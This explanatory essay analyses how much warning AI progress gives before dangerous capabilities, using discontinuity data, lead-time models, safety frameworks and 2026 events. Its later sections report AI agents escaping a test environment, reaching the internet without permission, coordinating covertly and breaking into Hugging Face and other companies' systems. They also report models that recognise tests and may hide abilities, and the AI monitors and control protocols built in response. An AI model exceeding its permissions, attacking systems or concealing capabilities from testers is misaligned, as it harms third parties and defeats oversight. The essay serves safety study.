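
AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked at how often other technologies have jumped. It measured a discontinuity by how many years early an advance came, given the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts counted anything over 10 years as substantial and anything over 100 as large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point clearly broke from it.

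*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts study of 38 trends, found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. It found that only ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity, and that each of these added more to some measure than another century on the old trend would have. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, though they didn't clearly improve the energy per dollar.

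Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. That is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to have jumps. A looser count of 50 technologies suggests about 8 percent.

The size of a discontinuity can also depend on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. New methods sometimes change the pace of progress as well as its level, as reasoning models seem to have done. One superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature for superconductivity then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

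The AI trends in the survey were smooth by this standard. The best chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that many people remember as the start of modern AI, did not produce such a jump in image recognition either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data for comparison.

But a ten-year threshold is far too long for AI today. Under it, o1-mini wouldn't count as a discontinuity, because it brought 13 months of progress in less than three and so came only about ten months early. Ten months hardly matters in the history of shipbuilding, but it can be longer than the gap between two generations of AI models.

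### Why a jump in the measurement can still surprise people

A burst is real if it remains when the questions are new to the models, answers can earn partial credit, every model is tested with the same harness, and each model is dated by when it was finished. By those standards, o1's jump was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The last 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness.

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing marking can still matter in practice, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer network may fail unless every step works. Someone who looks only at finished results will see failure for a long time and then sudden success, even if the model was improving steadily at each step.

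Small tests make progress look even more sudden. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 tries will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. But an attacker who can run it 1,000 times and easily tell when it succeeds has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

A better harness can also suddenly increase what people can do with a model. Astra was the same model in both ARC-AGI-3 setups, but a safety test that used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what people could do with it using the other harness.

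## How much warning each curve shape gives

Sudden progress is dangerous mainly because it can leave people no time to react. Frontier AI crosses a warning level of capability when a visible but limited harm or a worrying test result appears, and a danger level when severe harm becomes possible. The lead time is the calendar time between the two crossings.

People can't use all of that time. They first have to notice that AI has passed the warning level, and then they have to do something about it, such as repairing vulnerable software or passing a law. So

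usable warning = lead time − detection delay − response time

If the lead time is ten months, and people need three months to notice and four to respond, they finish with three months to spare. If noticing and responding together take longer than the lead time, they finish too late.

### The same gap, crossed in different ways

Suppose the warning level is 10 points above today's best score on some IQ-style scale, the danger level is 30 points above that score, and scores are rising by 24 points a year, about AI IQ's pace. Nobody knows where the real levels are, so these numbers only show how the shape of the curve matters.

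If the frontier rises by a steady 2 points a month, it crosses the warning level in month 5 and the danger level in month 15, which gives 10 months of warning.

Now suppose that the speed starts at 2 points a month but doubles every six months. After *t* months the score has risen by

(12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1) ≈ 17.3 × (2^(t/6) − 1)

This curve reaches 10 points after about 3.9 months and 30 points after about 8.7, so the lead time is only 4.8 months. Compared with the steady path, the warning comes one month earlier and the danger six months earlier. At the time of the warning, the score is only 2 points higher than on the steady path, which is less than one question on the Mensa test. People could easily think they were still on the steady path and had ten months left.

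If progress comes in jumps, the lead time depends on where the warning and danger levels, which are 20 points apart, lie relative to the jumps. Suppose the score stays flat except for a 24-point jump once a year. A jump that starts no more than 4 points below the warning level also reaches the danger level. For someone who doesn't know where the levels lie relative to the jumps, the chance of this is 4 in 24, or 1 in 6. Otherwise, the score reaches the danger level on the next jump, 12 months later. If the jumps are 40 points and come every 20 months, the chance that one jump crosses both levels is 1 in 2, and otherwise the lead time is 20 months.

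In both cases the average lead time is 10 months (5/6 × 12 and 1/2 × 20). Bursts don't shorten the average if the long-run pace is the same, but they make the lead time more variable, especially when their timing is irregular. If 24-point jumps come at random, once a year on average, the chance of a lead time under four months rises from about 17 percent to about 40 percent.

The speed of progress can matter more than its shape. A steady 60 points a year would give a lead time of 4 months, less than the accelerating path would. If the accelerating path started at a quarter of its speed and took two years to double it, the lead time would be 19 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but would still be dangerous to ski.

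### What testing and responding use up

Suppose developers test for the warning sign every six months and a response takes four months. They will then detect the sign between zero and six months after it appears, with an average delay of three months.

| Path | Lead time | Average usable warning | Chance of responding in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 24 points a year | 10 months | 3 months | 100% |
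| Speed doubling every six months | 4.8 months | −2.2 months | 13% |
| Jumps of 24 points every year | 0 or 12 months | 3 months | 83% |
| Jumps of 40 points every 20 months | 0 or 20 months | 3 months | 50% |

On the accelerating path, people respond in time only if a test falls within about three weeks of the crossing. There is also a 1 in 5 chance that no test falls between the two levels, in which case the first worrying result would come from a system already past the danger level. Monthly tests would raise the chance of responding in time from 13 percent to about 76 percent.

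Three of the paths have the same average usable warning but very different chances of success, because a few extra months in one case can't make up for a response that comes too late in another. Large jumps are sometimes better. A law that takes 15 months always comes too late on the steady path and with yearly jumps. With 40-point jumps, it comes in time about 4 times in 10, because a long flat stretch sometimes follows the warning.

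The table assumes that a test always detects the warning sign if it is there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, work out what happens when tests can miss it. In their model, each bit of progress beyond a threshold gives testers another chance to notice. If *k* is the detection rate per unit of progress, the chance that they have still noticed nothing after *x* units is

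e^(−kx)

They illustrate this on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. When the detection rate is 2, testers notice the crossing after half a unit of progress on average. When it is 0.5, they take an average of 1.5 units and have a just under 10 percent chance of missing the crossing altogether.

Testers are much more likely to miss the crossing if they have few tests for the higher levels. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, for example, the chance of missing it rises to about 10 percent for the better testers and 40 percent for the others. If the threshold is in the poorly tested part of the range, both groups will probably miss it. Testers who put all their effort into the run-up to a threshold therefore take a large risk, because a system can cross the threshold undetected and then face almost no further tests.

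Bova and colleagues measure the delay in units of progress instead of months. A delay of 6 points lasts three months on the steady path and only 1.7 months on the accelerating one. But 1.7 months is still more than a third of the lead time on the accelerating path, and a response that takes four months still takes four months when AI improves faster. One proposed solution is to let AI systems do part of the safety work, so that the response speeds up along with the danger. This requires people to trust those systems just when they have begun to worry about them.

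### A curve that levels off

If progress slows, the lead time can become very long. Suppose the speed starts at 2 points a month and halves every year. The frontier crosses the warning level in month 6, hardly later than on the steady path. But it doesn't reach the danger level until month 35, so the lead time is 29 months. If the speed halves every ten months instead, the total rise never exceeds 29 points, so the frontier never reaches the danger level.

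After six months, the scores on these two paths differ by only a third of a point, which is too small for any test to detect. Even the steady path is only about 2 points higher. So people who have just seen the warning can't know whether they have ten months, more than two years or unlimited time. They would be unwise to plan for the levelling curve just because they hope for it.

A slowdown in the general score could also be falsely reassuring. Bova and colleagues point out that danger may follow an S-shaped curve as general capability rises, staying low for a long time and then climbing steeply. If the steep part is just ahead, even a few more points could greatly increase the danger.

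### What a change of units can't alter

Rescaling the scores without changing their order can straighten a curve, but it can't change the date on which the frontier crossed a level. For example, one could rescale the accelerating path so that it rises by a steady 2 points a month. The warning and danger levels would then move from 10 and 30 points to 7.9 and 17.4, but the lead time would still be 4.8 months.

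Units affect forecasts because people usually extend whatever line looks straight on their chart. Suppose the best time horizon has risen from 4 to 8 hours in the past four months. One person might extend this linearly, adding 1 hour a month, while another extends it exponentially, doubling it every four months.

| Time horizon | Forecast from a straight line in hours | Forecast from an exponential |
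|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | month 8 | month 4 |
| 64 hours | month 56 | month 12 |

If 16 hours were the warning level and 64 hours the danger level, the straight line would give four years' warning and the exponential only eight months. Both curves fit the two readings exactly. Four months after the second reading, they would predict 12 and 16 hours, and METR's margin of error at that length is much wider than the four-hour difference. The longer record of time horizons favours the exponential so far, so planning for four years just because the chart is in hours is a big risk.

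Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by defining the levels as events in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which nobody could overlook. But Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, and AI might become able to do severe harm well before it transforms the economy.

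Tom Davidson models AI progress from growth in computing power and measures it by the share of human jobs that AI can do, weighted by economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI to go from 20 to 100 percent in about three years and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Three years is much longer than the 10 months of the steady path, but it is still a short time to negotiate a treaty. AI may also already be past the danger level for some kinds of harm when it reaches 20 percent.

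### Whether lesser dangers come first

All these calculations assume that AI reaches the warning level before the danger level. Bova and colleagues assume something similar when they order all dangers along a single dimension. They claim only "tentative support" for this assumption, based mainly on AI safety researchers and testing organisations expecting the more severe capabilities to be harder for AI to achieve.

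Some critics think that expecting small AI disasters before large ones amounts to believing in an IQ for AI, even if the people who expect this would deny it. In the picture they criticise, AI's general power rises past recognisable marks, a few limited disasters frighten everybody, and governments then agree to act. Their main evidence is the odd order in which AI abilities have arrived, with chess long before conversation. If experts couldn't predict that order, the critics see no reason to count on a small disaster coming first. They also object when people use the expected warnings as a reason not to slow down yet.

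The critics are right that a general score doesn't show which dangerous skill comes next. But some dangerous skills include lesser ones. An AI system that could break into computers all over the world, hide there and train stronger versions of itself could also find a few unknown flaws in common software, which criminals could use for blackmail. So the lesser ability can't come later than the greater one, though it could come at the same time, or so shortly before that nobody notices.

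According to one reply to the critics, a strong general factor in AI models' scores may mean less warning, even though people who believe in one often expect clear warnings. If dangerous skills all depend on the same underlying ability, they may arrive together, so nobody would see one of them alone first.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three skills, each of which would cause a visible but limited harm by itself. If each skill arrives at a random time within two years, independently of the others, the first arrives in month 6 on average and the last in month 18, which gives a lead time of 12 months. If the general factor makes all three arrive in the same month, there is no lead time.

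The reply works best for dangers that combine several skills of similar difficulty. When the danger is a harder version of one skill, a strong general factor helps because the easier version then reliably comes first. If the two versions arrived at independent, random times, the harder one would come first half the time. A strong general factor still doesn't guarantee a useful gap between them, because the gap depends on how much harder the greater danger is, and that can't be worked out from correlations between test scores.

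It is more practical to build a good test for each dangerous skill, such as hacking, manipulation or help with biological weapons, than to rely on the general score. These tests could also fail if AI systems deliberately do badly, testers don't bring out the systems' full abilities, or no suitable warning sign remains between today's systems and dangerous ones. But developers can work on each of these problems without first settling whether AI has an IQ.

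### Whether anyone would respond

A long lead time helps only if people use it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains why they might not, starting with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

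Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so everybody acts calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm solves this because everybody hears it and knows that the others do too. It may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expects no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. He thinks every sign will be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, and they were largely right. He therefore expects experts to disagree about how close AGI is until shortly before it arrives.

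Yudkowsky gives two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. These examples show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often that happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for their surprising outcomes.

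A reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely every month, the time already spent waiting gives no sign of whether it is close. The comparison is fair for progress by rare, random jumps, but poor for progress that people can follow from one model to the next.

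The essay is mostly about signs that AGI is near. A warning that does damage should be harder to explain away than a win at chess, but people may still try. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" as an obstacle. A company with a tight deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then work to justify doing so. People also get used to changes that once seemed far-fetched. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to stop AI from replacing them. Five years earlier that would have sounded like science fiction, but it soon seemed normal.

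Grace (2021) doubts that alarms are so important, even for fires. In a rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks societies usually respond to risks through accumulating evidence, growing discussion, and a few people willing to look foolish by speaking up early. She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes this response slower than it should be, but doesn't think it prevents one.

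Her account is more convincing as a description of how public concern grows. If people start to respond before the warning is beyond dispute, part of the response no longer has to fit within the lead time. For example, if they have done half of a four-month response by the time AI reaches the warning level, their chance of finishing in time rises from 13 to 46 percent on the accelerating path with tests every six months.

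Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that the rarity of natural alarms is the problem, because somebody has to build an alarm and nobody has. Another reader of his essay suggested that governments and companies could choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it, since people react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Agreeing on the sign in advance would also shorten the response time, because people would not have to debate what it means after it appears.

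### Learning from gradual progress

The most hopeful view is that gradual progress gives developers many small chances to correct mistakes. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. Developers could prepare for such a leap only by treating weak systems with unusual caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

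It therefore releases systems step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes another purpose, to "give society time to adapt". Both purposes depend on the lead time. If developers need four months to learn from one system and apply the lesson to the next, the steady path leaves time for two full rounds between the warning and the danger. The accelerating path leaves time for one, and a jump that crosses both levels leaves time for none.

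MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* mainly that OpenAI is unclear about how fast it expects progress to be and that its plan relies on unproven assumptions. The complaint about speed is strong, because "continuous" progress rules out a leap but could still give either ten years of warning or ten weeks.

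The plan also works only if the next system fails in ways the current one already has. A developer who fixes a chatbot's rude answers learns little about a system that can hide what it is doing. Lessons are more likely to carry over when the systems are similar, which is a reason to prefer many small steps to a few large ones, even if the average speed is the same.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for starting early because time during the takeoff, when people can study capable systems, is worth more than time beforehand. It might therefore be worth reaching the warning level sooner if that leaves more time afterwards. In the steady example, moving the warning from month 5 to month 2 while the danger stays at month 15 would lengthen the lead time from 10 to 13 months.

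But whatever brings the warning forward will often bring the danger forward too. If faster development moved the warning to month 2 and the danger to month 10, the lead time would shrink to 8 months, leaving people less time to learn. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect progress to slow after the warning, such as a shortage of computing power or an agreement between developers.

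## Warning signs and test schedules in practice

Cyberattacks provide the best real example of a lead time, because OpenAI defined two levels of skill in advance and announced when its models reached each one. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI can't release a model at the "High" level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

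According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. A Critical model can almost certainly do what a High model does, so there was little risk that models would reach Critical before High.

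### From High to Critical in seven months

Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on 10 December that the company was planning as though any new model could be High. Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution.

In early August, OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The main evidence, given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), is that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

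OpenAI's two labels came 208 days apart, or just under seven months. The true lead time could be shorter or longer. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell slightly short of High, a later model crossed that level and the gap was shorter. Astra must have become this capable before anyone tested it. OpenAI then took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer, though it began tightening its security before it was sure.

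### What Britain's tests would have forecast

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons like METR's for cyber tasks, at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

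The two estimates give very different forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, almost five doublings short of 8 hours. Models would reach 8 hours in about January 2029 if the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in about September 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six. Six tasks are too few to establish an 8-hour horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat off the trend, but both forecasts still look far too slow.

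The November and February estimates would also have been poor guides to OpenAI's levels. If someone had guessed in February that a Critical model would need to handle tasks ten times as long as a High one, the November estimate would have given 27 months of warning and the February estimate 16. The actual warning was seven months.

AISI also runs two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

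A model completes a range only if it succeeds at every step, so completions can appear suddenly. If the steps were independent, raising accuracy per step from 90 to 98.4 percent would raise the completion rate on the 32-step range from 3 to 60 percent. AISI therefore also records the average number of steps a model completes, which should rise earlier and more smoothly.

The ranges are easier than most real targets in some ways, because the networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems.

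### The attacks during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

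| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, which are supposed to work separately |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then resumes testing |
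| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents have done |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI noticed the break-in eight days after it began, and the public learned whose models were involved two days later.

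Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without authorisation in three incidents, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The Anadolu Agency dates the earliest to April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests by an outside partner.

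The main cause of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. Astra was not involved. So the first widely visible harm came while the best released models were still below Critical, as people who expect small disasters before large ones would hope. But OpenAI named Astra Critical only 42 days after it admitted responsibility. If the unauthorised internet access on 26 May counts as the warning, it came 98 days before the Critical rating, and OpenAI took 54 of those days to understand what was happening.

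### Whether anyone treated them as warnings

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and appears to have taken it seriously, since it quickly delayed work on its main product. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running its best models wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

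The attack was not the only reason for the pauses, because OpenAI gave Astra's test results as a second reason. The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run 38 days after the disclosure and began releasing Astra within a week of the restart.

People saw warning signs before the attack and carried on. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating, even though another team had observed some of it in May. A company can therefore have all the evidence it needs and still get no warning if the evidence doesn't reach the people who can stop the test. This is not quite the same problem as the fear of embarrassment that Yudkowsky describes in his essay on fire alarms.

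Anthropic's first account to politicians shows how an explanation can weaken a warning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. A badly configured test explains how a model could reach a real company's computers, but not why the model attacked them.

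Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. Anthropic has since given six external researchers the same access as employees, and it plans to spend at least $1 billion on independent testing over five years, with the consulting firm Accenture matching that amount (The Korea Times gives both figures). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

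Critics thought this far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei assumes careful operations and moderate caution can make the danger small, while his company keeps racing towards superintelligence. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, published the day before the company's shares went on sale on 19 November. Investors were less worried and put in more than $81 billion.

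The political response has been slower and mostly non-binding. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states told it to preserve its documents. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei and his critics were still debating proposed federal rules in early December, when Astra had been Critical for three months.

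### How a speed becomes a test schedule

Developers can't test a model for every danger every day, so they have to decide how much it may improve between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to retest whenever effective compute had grown by a fixed multiple. It also required a test every three months, because better training methods and tools can improve a model that hasn't grown.

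It also included a safety margin. The tests were supposed to be strict enough that a model that only just passed would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The margin is meant to serve the same purpose as the gap between the warning and danger levels in the lead-time model.

How many months this gives depends on growth. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor *m* is

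months = 12 × ln *m* / ln *g*

Suppose a developer retests after every fourfold increase, and a model barely passes. By the next test, its sixfold margin below the danger level will have shrunk to a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time until the next test | Time until the danger level | Time left after the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 20 months | 4.4 months |
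| 10 times | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

A compute-based rule brings the next test forward when growth speeds up, but faster growth also leaves less time to respond. At tenfold growth, a response that takes four months would come too late in this worst case.

Testing only at fixed intervals can fail if progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 3.2-fold in the six months between tests, well within a sixfold margin. At a hundredfold a year, it grows tenfold in that time, which exceeds the margin, so a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold a year doubles the speed of progress on a logarithmic scale, and METR thinks AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks.

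Anthropic found the schedule hard to keep even at the old speed. Anthropic (2026) lists its shortcomings in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams wanted more time to bring out the model's full abilities. Some tests left out basic techniques for doing so, such as letting the model make several attempts and taking the best. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. This is a reasonable trade if progress is steady, since a bad test can miss a danger, but it leaves less protection against a sudden acceleration.

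The margin was an even bigger problem. In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. So the safety margin depended on smooth progress, even though it should have protected against sudden jumps.

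Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "early warning" tests, which are meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical capability level, so that the company has time to prepare. OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it. Under European law, OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. This matters because, in AISI's tests, updating one model to a later version was enough for it to complete a new range.

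### The rules now in force

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rewritten policy relies on a public list of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic expects missed goals to reflect badly on it but calls the goals "no hard commitments".

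The old policy committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, even if its competitors carried on. The new policy dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic has clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can't plan on a pause as they could under the old policy.

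The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models now cross it if they double the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes one. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automating the work of junior researchers, but said it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had. On 2 November it told investors that it might be approaching the threshold for doubling the pace. In an updated filing eight days later, it said they should treat that threshold as already reached, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports.

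According to Playtech, Anthropic reassessed the risk of current and future systems without any new technical breakthrough. If the models themselves had gone from one state to the other in eight days, the lead time would have been extremely short. The February statement was the more useful warning because it came nine months earlier, but it was much easier to overlook because Anthropic's formal answer was that the model had not crossed the line.

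OpenAI now relies more on watching its models continuously. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets rules for research, use by its own staff, and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

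Other AI systems monitor the models' actions and reasoning. When they report a likely serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored.

The early results are encouraging. In September a model in training reached the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July attack, and the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had used what it learned from that attack to improve the monitors.

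Monitoring cuts the detection delay from weeks to minutes, but only for things that models do. It can't detect a capability that a model hasn't yet used, so developers still need capability tests.

### Tests that are too easy

The best models have begun to get perfect scores on tests meant to show how dangerous they are. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Besides these tests, OpenAI needed experts to decide whether Astra was Critical.

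AISI is in a similar position. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI keep measuring the trend, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. In the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and models would probably still improve with more.

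A test at its ceiling can still show that a model has passed the warning level, but not how far past it the model is or whether the next model is a small or large improvement. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, but if progress is fast, models may soon reach the ceiling on these too. METR has had the same problem with its longest tasks.

### Models that know they are being tested

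A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Anthropic's investor prospectus warns of this, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If a model hides an ability during tests, developers could see flat progress until the model uses that ability elsewhere.

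Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they had read about the test online and thought the scoring program would also check how they got it. So they kept attacking real systems for days. OpenAI found that its own version of the program didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

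OpenAI later built imitation targets to test whether models would attack systems outside their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, and OpenAI had trained it specifically to respect such limits. But a model that detected the imitation would also have left the targets alone. Testers would need to know whether Astra detected it to tell which explanation is right, and a more capable model is likely to be better at spotting a fake.
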